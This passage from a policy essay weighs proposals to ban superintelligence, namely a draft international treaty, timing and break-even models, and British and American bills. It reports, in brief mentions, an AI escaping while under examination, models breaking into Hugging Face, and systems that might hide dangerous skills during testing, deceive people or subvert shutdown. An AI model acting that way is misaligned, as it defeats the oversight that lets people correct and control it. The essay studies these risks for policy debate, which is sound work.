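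The conditions may therefore be impossible to meet, although Ball's objection does not prove it. All three replies leave a gap between the most capable system that people can safely study and the one they want to build. Some supporters will say that if nobody can get good evidence of safety without risking extinction, nobody should build superintelligence and the ban should never end. But they can't then describe the ban as a temporary delay that gives up little, or defend it by its option value, which depends on people learning something while they wait. Supporters who want the ban to end one day need somebody to pay for the research and somebody to judge when scientists agree, and the Statement provides for neither.

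## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty: a ban based on a forecast

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that sets out how a ban would work, which the *Statement on Superintelligence* had not done. Their first main argument is a forecast that companies will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Their second is that governments should stop well short of the point where AI becomes dangerous, because nobody can tell in advance when that will be. Only the second argument relies on a precautionary principle.

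### What the treaty would restrict

The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its executive council. Scher and colleagues want the ban to apply everywhere because they estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

The central limit applies to the computation that developers use to train a model, counted in single arithmetic operations.

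| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | No training allowed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Training allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | No restriction |

Several models already in use took more computation to train than the upper limit would allow. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale.

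A limit on computation would not work for long by itself, because better algorithms get the same results with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. The drafters concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

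To verify compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Officials would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, which is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If a country or group kept working towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means.

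The ban could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it, though they leave these open to debate. Research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would need a years-long record of success and an established consensus that its methods work. Lifting the ban would also require strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. These conditions are more specific than those in the Statement, but they do not include public consent, and the global project would be close to the monopoly that Dean Ball feared.

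### A forecast and a margin of safety

Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on track to solve the alignment problem before they build the first superintelligent system, and that a misaligned superintelligence would plausibly cause human extinction. They open by citing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which claims that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone.

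If the forecast is right, carrying on will most likely lead to catastrophe, and a ban can be justified without the precautionary principle. An engineer who expects a bridge to collapse can close it without a special rule about uncertainty. The paralysis objection does not apply either, because the case for a ban already rests on comparing the likely results of acting and not acting. A critic has to dispute the forecast, and Scher and colleagues leave room for that. They offer only "general intuitions" about why alignment is hard and say they will not fully defend their view.

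They also have an argument for readers who are less pessimistic. Many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. This argument still depends on a forecast, though it assumes a lower probability of extinction.

In their second argument, they answer the question "Why not wait and pause later?" They argue that because researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, governments should "set conservative limits on AI development, rather than risk overshooting catastrophic thresholds". This is the margin-of-safety version of the precautionary principle, which Richard Stewart illustrated with American air quality rules.

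The comparison with air quality also shows a weakness. Regulators can observe the concentrations at which polluted air makes people ill, but nobody has observed the level of computation at which AI becomes catastrophic, so nobody knows how large the safety margin is. Models trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations have not caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues can still defend a lower limit on the grounds that algorithms will probably improve before the treaty takes effect. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would match those models in about 18 months.

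A regulator also needs some reason to have a limit before using a margin of safety to decide where to set it. The second argument doesn't require a high probability of extinction, but it still requires evidence that more capable systems could be catastrophic.

### A break-even calculation

The figure of 10 per cent makes it possible to compare the treaty's benefits with its costs. The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose that advanced AI would avert 6 million deaths a year and that the world has 8.2 billion people. A ten-year ban then costs 60 million lives. It breaks even when

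risk of extinction × share of the risk removed × 8.2 billion = 6 million × years of the ban

The ban breaks even at a risk of about 0.7 per cent if it removes the risk for good, and at about 7 per cent if it removes only a tenth of the risk. Longer bans need a higher risk to justify them.

| Length of ban | Removes all the risk | Removes half | Removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.7% | 1.5% | 7.3% |
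| 30 years | 2.2% | 4.4% | 22% |
| 50 years | 3.7% | 7.3% | 37% |

A 10 per cent risk is enough to justify every ban in the first two columns. If a ban would remove a tenth of the risk, a 10 per cent risk justifies keeping it for only about 14 years. Since the treaty might last for decades, its supporters have to show that people would use the time to make superintelligence much safer. A ban that ended with the problem unsolved would only postpone the danger. People would still benefit from living through the intervening years, but a count of deaths leaves that out.

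Counting future generations lowers all these figures. If extinction would also prevent the births of ten more generations of 8.2 billion people, the loss is 11 times as large. The ten-year ban then breaks even at 0.07 per cent if it removes all the risk, and at 0.7 per cent if it removes a tenth. With a quadrillion future people, almost any ban would pass, which is the same problem as in Pascal's mugging. But if enforcing the ban raised the risk of extinction through war by more than it reduced the risk from AI, counting future people would strengthen the case against it. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the underlying idea that risks to human existence carry a moral weight that ordinary risks lack.

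The assumption of 6 million deaths is just as important. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, a ten-year ban would result in about 620 million preventable deaths. The ban would then break even at a risk of 7.6 per cent if it removed all the danger, and at 76 per cent if it removed a tenth of it.

### Bostrom's timing model

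The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI, takes this possibility seriously. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. He considers only what would be best for people who already exist.

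His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People now have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, they might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where p is the chance that it kills everyone, and this holds for any p below 97 per cent. That threshold depends on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

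People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, and people die at a constant rate until the launch. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch at once. The table shows some of his results.

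| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, people gain little by waiting, and if it is fast, a short wait gives them most of the benefit.

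When Bostrom gives less weight to distant years, most of the waits in the table get longer. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. Expecting a better life after the launch shortens the waits, as does giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor, because they have less to lose. In a version that combines discounting, a better life and some aversion to risk, an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of 8.4 years. The launch would then still have about a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

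He also expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year and 5 per cent for five years after that. If the initial risk is 20 or 50 per cent, the best pause is then about 16 months. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach the capability quickly and pause just before using it widely.

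Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He worries that a tightly enforced international ban could become permanent, because there would be nowhere left for development to continue. He is more open to a leading company using its head start to take precautions, or to the United States and China suspending their largest training runs for a fixed period.

### Assumptions and replies

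The waits in Bostrom's table are too short because he assumes a constant death rate. He gives everyone a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people are young or middle-aged, and most of their deaths will come late in life. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.76 per cent of people die each year. Using that rate in his formula raises the best wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure is somewhat lower, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, a ban of several years could benefit people alive today on Bostrom's own terms.

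His model also assumes that medicine would otherwise improve little. He acknowledges that if people could count on a 90 per cent drop in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. The treaty would make such an advance more likely than a ban on all AI would, because it lets researchers build narrow systems for particular uses.

The published replies mostly concern ethics. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future people and most of what existing people care about besides their own well-being. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. The comparison with surgery is flawed for this reason, since a patient chooses the operation but a few companies would be deciding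 for everyone.

In comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Another commenter argued that, by the paper's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not defend caring only about existing people as the correct view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one.

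Counting future generations would greatly change the best time to launch. An earlier model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), compares the danger of launching with the other extinction risks that accumulate while humanity waits. It is best to launch once another year of safety research would remove no more risk than another year of waiting would add. Suppose again that the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year. The best wait is then about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1 per cent. If the other dangers were ten times greater, the best wait would be about eight years. A ban lasting decades is therefore easier to defend if future people count, but only while safety research keeps making progress and other extinction risks stay low.

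### Pausing now or later

Scher and colleagues want to stop development before dangerous systems exist, while Bostrom thinks a pause is most valuable once researchers have such a system to examine. This looks safe in his model because he assumes all the danger comes at launch, but a system might escape while researchers are examining it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

Scher and colleagues also give practical reasons for acting early. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control how people use computers as well as how they train models. Chips also become harder to track as they spread, and states may build secret data centres. They doubt that early AI systems could solve the alignment problem during a short pause, because systems capable of solving it might be misaligned.

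*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what safety research would have to achieve during a delay. Some of the danger comes from operating a model and grows each month, and some comes from each step to a stronger model. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, developing AI at full speed for 18 months carries a 75 per cent chance of losing control of it. A regulator could hold the monthly risk to about 1 per cent and delay development by no more than a year only if safety research were at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity.

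In one policy that Gan studies, a company puts all its computing power into safety research first and resumes development afterwards. Even when the research is only just productive enough for this policy to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Gan also finds that later research may achieve more per month, as Bostrom expects, but a late pause cannot undo risks that people have already taken.

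This supports an early pause more than a ban lasting decades. If safety research is productive, a year or two may remove most of the danger. If it is hopeless, even decades will not be enough, and the only way to avoid the danger is never to build superintelligence. A long but temporary ban makes the most sense if research is slow but eventually succeeds. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and can shorten it if the problem turns out to be easier.

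### Radical optionality

The same uncertainty has led other writers to oppose a ban. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) accept that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do. They conclude that governments should quickly build the capacity to regulate but hold off on strict rules until the need for them is clear. Bullock (2026) contrasts this strategy with both permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle.

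Winter and Bullock want companies to report on their most advanced models, publish their safety plans and submit to independent audits. They also want legal protection for whistleblowers, more government testing, and rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. They think governments should spend almost without limit on this preparation because the cost is trivial compared with the stakes. The work has to start early because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information take years.

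They object to early rules on the grounds that governments predict technology badly and find it hard to change course. The personal computer made a 1992 American law on home taping mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying DeepSeek-R1.

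That example supports both sides. Winter and Bullock conclude that an agency should be able to update the definition quickly. The treaty's council could also adjust its limits. Such changes would help if a threshold were out of date, but not if nobody could enforce it. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms keep improving, the limit would eventually have to cover ordinary home computers. They would rather stop the research than monitor everyone's computer.

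Winter and Bullock reject the strong version of the precautionary principle as bad policy. They call the argument from catastrophic harm theoretically sound but doubt that it favours restricting AI, because authoritarian states would probably continue the research and AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The objection about authoritarian states is weaker against a treaty that includes China, though China would have to want one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models how high the risk must be before a pause becomes a state's best response to its rival.

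They also prefer to start from the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is reasonable evidence about most inventions but weak evidence about extinction, as the Earth's survival was in the collider debate.

Whether to ban superintelligence now or build the capacity to ban it later depends largely on whether governments would get a warning in time. Take the earlier example of a ten-year ban that results in 60 million deaths and removes the risk for good. Suppose that, if the danger is real, a government that waits will impose the same ban if it is warned in time, and otherwise everyone dies. If the risk is 10 per cent, waiting is better only if the chance of a timely warning is above 93 per cent. If the risk is 1 per cent, a chance above 27 per cent is enough. Audits and whistleblowers would make a timely warning more likely, while secret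 data centres and AI that speeds up its own development would make one less likely.

### The ban without the forecast

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent does not expect catastrophe but still has a good case for an effective ban, even a long one. At a risk of 1 per cent, the illustrative figures justify a ban of about 14 years if it is fully effective, or about seven years if it removes half the risk. At that level of risk, the case for a halt of several decades would depend on counting future generations.

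A person who refuses to put any number on the risk can argue only from the margin of safety. Credible evidence that more capable systems could be catastrophic would support a limit on training, with enough control over research to stop better algorithms from defeating it. But the limit could be higher than the treaty's, and governments could raise it as they learned more. A margin of safety does not by itself justify a halt lasting decades.

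Governments could adopt some of the treaty's early steps without accepting either argument for a ban. Scher and colleagues propose introducing the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence between states. Winter and Bullock consider an international ban bad policy, but they ask its supporters to back the reporting rules and whistleblower protections they propose. The two groups disagree about using monitoring to stop development, because Winter and Bullock want to impose only negligible burdens on AI companies for now.

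## The British bill of 2026: restricting the steps before superintelligence

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would need the United States and China to agree. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wants Britain to ban it at home first and then seek an international agreement. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the group's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Parliament. Much of the bill restricts existing systems and research, which complicates the common objection that a technology can't be banned before it exists.

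### The Lords debate on a moratorium

On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether the government should propose an international moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened by quoting a warning from the government's AI Security Institute about a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". He argued that states had signed treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons in times as turbulent as these.

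Several speakers argued along the lines of the precautionary principle, though nobody named it. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, said that even a 1 per cent risk "would be unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry", a threshold argument like those about particle colliders. He also said that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the 2023 survey, only 38 per cent did. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until people could build wisdom and love into machines and shut them down safely. His position comes close to a strong version of the principle, because nobody knows what would count as proof that a machine is wise.

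Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on whether to make companies submit their models for safety testing. Lord Markham, a Conservative, worried that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first, since it would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme. But three weeks earlier, in a debate also on Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Goldsmith had pointed out that the most advanced AI depends on scarce chips in massive data centres, which governments can monitor. Hunt had in any case asked for an international moratorium.

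Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who replied, offered no moratorium. She said that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She argued that leading in the development and deployment of AI would keep Britain "safest of all". *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) describes this answer as a way of dismissing Hunt's call. Regulating use has the same gap as the Hawaii bill, since a system could escape before anyone used it. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones added that nobody can regulate the use of a system that people no longer control.

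### What the bill would do

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September through a ten-minute rule motion (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026), which lets an MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI had written the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). In his speech, Sobel compared superintelligence to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

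The purpose clause of ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has three aims: to prevent the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom, to monitor and restrict its precursors, and to make "demonstrable progress" towards an international ban. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

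*Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons on the bill Sobel introduced, quotes the same definition, with "capability" in place of "capabilities". Its outline of the offences, the precursor rules and the treaty duty also matches the draft, which is the source of the details below. An earlier amendment by Sobel used a different definition, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* gives as systems that can autonomously "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The amendment required all three abilities, whereas the bill requires a threat to national security and any one of its five ways of defeating the authorities.

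The draft divides precursors into three kinds.

| Precursor | What the draft names | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity built mainly for AI | Designated suppliers record their customers and report to the government |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take prescribed precautions against improving these skills |
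| Accelerants | AI research that AI systems largely carry out themselves | Outright ban |

The American bill also singles out dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, according to Senator Sanders's office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

Anyone who developed superintelligence intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Automated AI research would carry the same penalties. The home secretary could send inspectors to test a company's systems and could suspend its work. In an emergency, the home secretary could also order a company that had broken no rule to stop an activity for up to six months, and could renew the order.

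The prohibition binds the government as well as companies, and the draft makes no exception for approved laboratories. This avoids the monopoly that Dean Ball feared the *Statement on Superintelligence* would lead to. But the draft sets no condition for ending the ban, so Parliament would have to repeal or amend the law even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

The bill is unlikely to become law. Bills of this kind rarely pass without government support, and MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), published on the day of Sobel's speech, reported that the government had refused to support the bill but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Sobel wants ministers to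 take up the subject when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

### Impossible, undefined or absent

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, called for an international treaty against superintelligence in the online magazine Persuasion. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about the social and economic effects of AI at Stanford, replied there that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist". This could mean that superintelligence is impossible, that nobody can define it, or that nobody has built it yet. The British government has expressed the first two doubts. Lloyd says in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) that people still debate the definition of superintelligence and "whether it is achievable". But a month earlier, she had said in a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the possibility "must be taken seriously".

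#### Impossible

Kaplan denies that AI could improve itself without limit, though he does not say outright that superintelligence is impossible. He imagines a programmer who cuts the time a browser takes to load a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second. The browser can never load a page before someone asks for it, so improvement has a limit, but the browser still becomes a hundred times faster before reaching it. Superintelligence requires only that the limit for AI be well above human ability.

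If superintelligence is impossible, a ban that covers only superintelligence would not stop anyone from building anything that works, just as a ban on perpetual motion machines would not. A critic therefore cannot argue both that superintelligence is impossible and that banning it would deprive people of the cures it would have found.

The harm would come from the precursor rules, which restrict real systems whether or not superintelligence is possible. Under the draft, work designed to improve a precursor skill counts as facilitating superintelligence. If such a skill materially improves, the draft also presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. A developer could therefore go to prison for this work even if superintelligence is impossible.

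Someone who is 90 per cent sure that superintelligence is impossible should discount the rules' main benefit by 90 per cent and count their drawbacks in full. The rules would still have some benefit, because an AI system that breaks into computer networks is dangerous even if it never leads to superintelligence. The ban on automated AI research is harder to defend on this view, because such research is not harmful in itself.

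#### Undefined

A vague definition is a serious fault in a law that can send people to prison for life, because people have to know what it forbids. Kaplan argues that no test separates current systems from superintelligent ones, or harmless research from research that leads to superintelligence. He concludes that an effective ban would have to stop all related research and withdraw the most advanced systems from sale. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, was milder in the Lords on 8 January, when he complained that regulation will always lag behind AI until countries agree on definitions.

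The bill avoids part of this problem because its definition doesn't require anyone to measure intelligence, which Kaplan thinks is a subjective judgement, like beauty. The definition also doesn't require a system to have goals of its own, which Kaplan argues computers lack. A perfectly obedient system would qualify if its owner could use it to overpower the state.

The definition may still be too broad. Under the draft, almost any program that adapts in ways its developers did not fully specify counts as an AI system, and "circumvent" sets a low bar. A program that attacked power stations and evaded the police might qualify even if it were better than humans only at hacking. Parliament could reduce this problem by requiring that a system be able to defeat the authorities as a whole. But even a precise definition would not provide a test, because letting a system try to defeat the army would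 be unsafe.

#### Absent

That nobody has built superintelligence is a weak reason not to ban it. In the 1980s a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, when nobody could keep one alive for more than a couple of days. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, told the Lords on 8 January that the rule had lasted 40 years and that people were now debating it again. Hunt used the same example to argue that legislators should settle the moral question before the technology arrives.

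An early ban is also less disruptive in one way, because no company yet depends on selling the product. It may also be the only kind that works, since a ban passed after someone had built an uncontrollable system would come too late. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, draws a similar lesson from the first atomic test in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an essay for the London defence think tank RUSI. Physicists calculated beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead only after concluding that this was extremely unlikely. Browne says that AI scientists cannot offer similar reassurance.

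Scientists following the embryo rule can count the days and know when to stop, but AI developers have no such test for superintelligence and might not recognise it until they had built it. The fact that superintelligence does not yet exist is therefore a problem mainly because it makes a test harder to develop.

### From a future system to present skills

The precursor rules deal with this problem by restricting things people can observe now. Inspectors can test whether a present system can break into a computer network without human direction, but they cannot test whether a future one would overpower the government. The draft lets ministers specify the tests and thresholds that count as evidence that a skill has improved.

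The incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face illustrates the difference. Kaplan points out that OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told its model to attempt advanced attacks, and that the model then completed its task and reported the results. He takes this as proof that AI does not develop goals of its own. The precursor rules would be based on the model's ability to break in, so nobody would have to settle that question to apply them.

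Because of these rules, much of the bill follows Richard Stewart's margin-of-safety version of the precautionary principle rather than his prohibitory version. A ban on superintelligence alone would prohibit the dangerous activity itself, whereas the rules on skills would stop developers well before they came close to superintelligence.

The draft is an imperfect fit for the idea of a safety margin. A safety margin, such as an air quality limit, is a fixed level, while the draft requires developers to avoid any "material" improvement, meaning one that an expert would consider a meaningful increase in that system's own ability. A small company that improved its system's hacking skill from very poor to mediocre might therefore break the rule, even if better systems were already on sale. A limit on the level of skill would be easier to justify as a safety margin. The draft already uses such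 a limit for emergency orders, which can be issued only if a skill has reached or is approaching a level that threatens national security.

The ban on automated AI research remains prohibitory, and is stricter than Stewart's version because it makes no exception for work that a developer can show to be safe. Developers could comply by having a person approve each important stage of the research in advance, which would slow the work without ending it. The draft does not explicitly require this approval to be more than a formality, although its definition of the dangerous skills disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement.

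### Whether the precursor rules are proportionate

ControlAI's draft has its own proportionality requirement. Before prescribing precautions against dangerous skills, the home secretary would have to publish a "precautionary assessment" explaining how training might improve those skills and how each precaution would help. The assessment would also have to show that the precautions restrict no more than necessary. The home secretary would have to review it at least every six months. The burden on each developer would have to match the risk that their work would improve a dangerous skill.

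The assessment covers only part of how a catastrophe could happen. The home secretary would have to explain how training could make a system better at acquiring money, but not how that ability would lead to the system overpowering the state. Precautions could therefore pass the assessment even if the skill they restricted posed little danger.

Daniel Steel's test of proportionality is more demanding. A precaution fails if the principle behind it would also forbid it, or if a less burdensome precaution would do. The first condition is the harder one for the rule on hacking to meet, because the skills that help an attacker find weaknesses also help a defender fix them. Kaplan notes that Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found more than 10,000 severe software flaws, and thinks it could have repaired many of them almost as quickly. If British developers could not improve such systems while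 hostile states did, the rule might itself put national security at risk. An exemption for defensive work would reduce this danger but create a loophole, since the same system can be used for attack and defence. Britain could still buy defensive systems from abroad, because the offences apply only to work carried out substantially in the United Kingdom.

Registering the customers of large computing suppliers easily passes the first part of the test because it prohibits nothing. It also partly answers Kaplan's objection that a data centre seen from a satellite might be streaming films or processing shopping orders. Suppliers would report who was using their AI chips and, as far as they knew, for what. A customer could lie about the purpose, but a very large order would still attract attention.

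The second part of the test is harder to meet for the other skills, because the draft defines some of them too broadly. Its definition of acquiring money includes earning enough revenue to buy services, which an AI agent running an online shop might do. Its definition of dangerous technology includes vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", so a system that designed cars by itself could fall under the rule. Kaplan's main example of AI's benefits is the self-driving car, which he expects to prevent most of the more than one million road deaths each year. The draft would not restrict the software that drives such a car, but it might restrict an AI system that designed a safer one. Narrower definitions would protect these uses with little loss of safety.

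A less restrictive law might keep only the computing register, compulsory safety tests of the kind Tarassenko suggested, and the power to issue emergency orders. Developers could improve their systems until a test revealed a dangerous level of skill. As with Winter and Bullock's plan to delay strict rules, this would be the more proportionate choice only if the warning came in time. The warning might come too late if dangerous skills appeared suddenly or a system hid them during testing.

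## The American bill of 2026: a permanent ban and a temporary pause

Unlike the British bill, which would apply to work done in the United Kingdom, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. They want to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules for it, and these two restrictions need different arguments.

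### What the bill would do

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes when the pause would begin and end. The table combines her account with other reports of the bill.

| Restriction | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Superintelligence, and systems with any of six "precursor" traits | Only if Congress repeals it |
| Pause | Systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations | When the new department has its full staff and has set clear rules |
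| Approval | Companies that build or sell advanced AI | No end; it begins after the pause |

After the pause, each of these companies would need a charter from the Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), developers would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The Hawaii bill controlled only deployment.

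The computing threshold for the pause is ten times the upper limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Developers could therefore still train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. Like the treaty's limit, the threshold would become less effective as algorithms improved.

People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but it has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

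### Whether the definition reaches existing systems

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defined superintelligence in two ways, and a system had to meet only one. The first definition covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The second covered systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The text that followed is narrower. As Stan describes it, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

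The ban's earlier wording may cover a product already on sale. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means an AI system that equals human reasoning. If Brockman is right, Astra matches people across a broad range of tasks, and the ban as first described would have covered it. Critics could then no longer call the target speculative. But the sponsors would have to justify taking away something people already use, and they could not say that the ban would give up only hypothetical benefits.

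The later wording makes this less likely, but it leaves open whose performance a system must beat and how to count the tasks. A model may write better contracts than most people and worse ones than a good lawyer. Translation between 100 languages could count as one task or as 9,900, one for each language pair in each direction. The *Statement on Superintelligence* largely avoids both problems, because its definition refers to all humans and essentially all tasks. The definition in a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, combined superhuman performance with long-term autonomous operation, according to Congress Docket. A system that only answered questions would not have met it.

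The precursor traits widen the ban much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI for what tomorrow's AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of such a trait as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six listed traits, and both intentional and reckless violations would be crimes. The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to bypass restrictions to hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

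Reason argues that today's models already have some of these traits, because the sponsors said in September that current AI can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Courts could disagree about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. They could also read "automate" as covering only systems that can do the whole job without people, which would exclude many current models. The trait of deceiving humans is harder to narrow, since any model that can bluff at poker arguably has it.

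According to Reason, the pause would hardly matter because the permanent ban would already cover the most capable systems. The sponsors seem to intend something milder. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after removing the forbidden trait. But it is doubtful that anyone could remove the capacity to deceive from a model that understands people well enough to be useful. If the bill banned each trait only above a set level, it would be easier to obey and clearer about which systems the sponsors consider dangerous.

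### Why the pause is easier to justify than the ban

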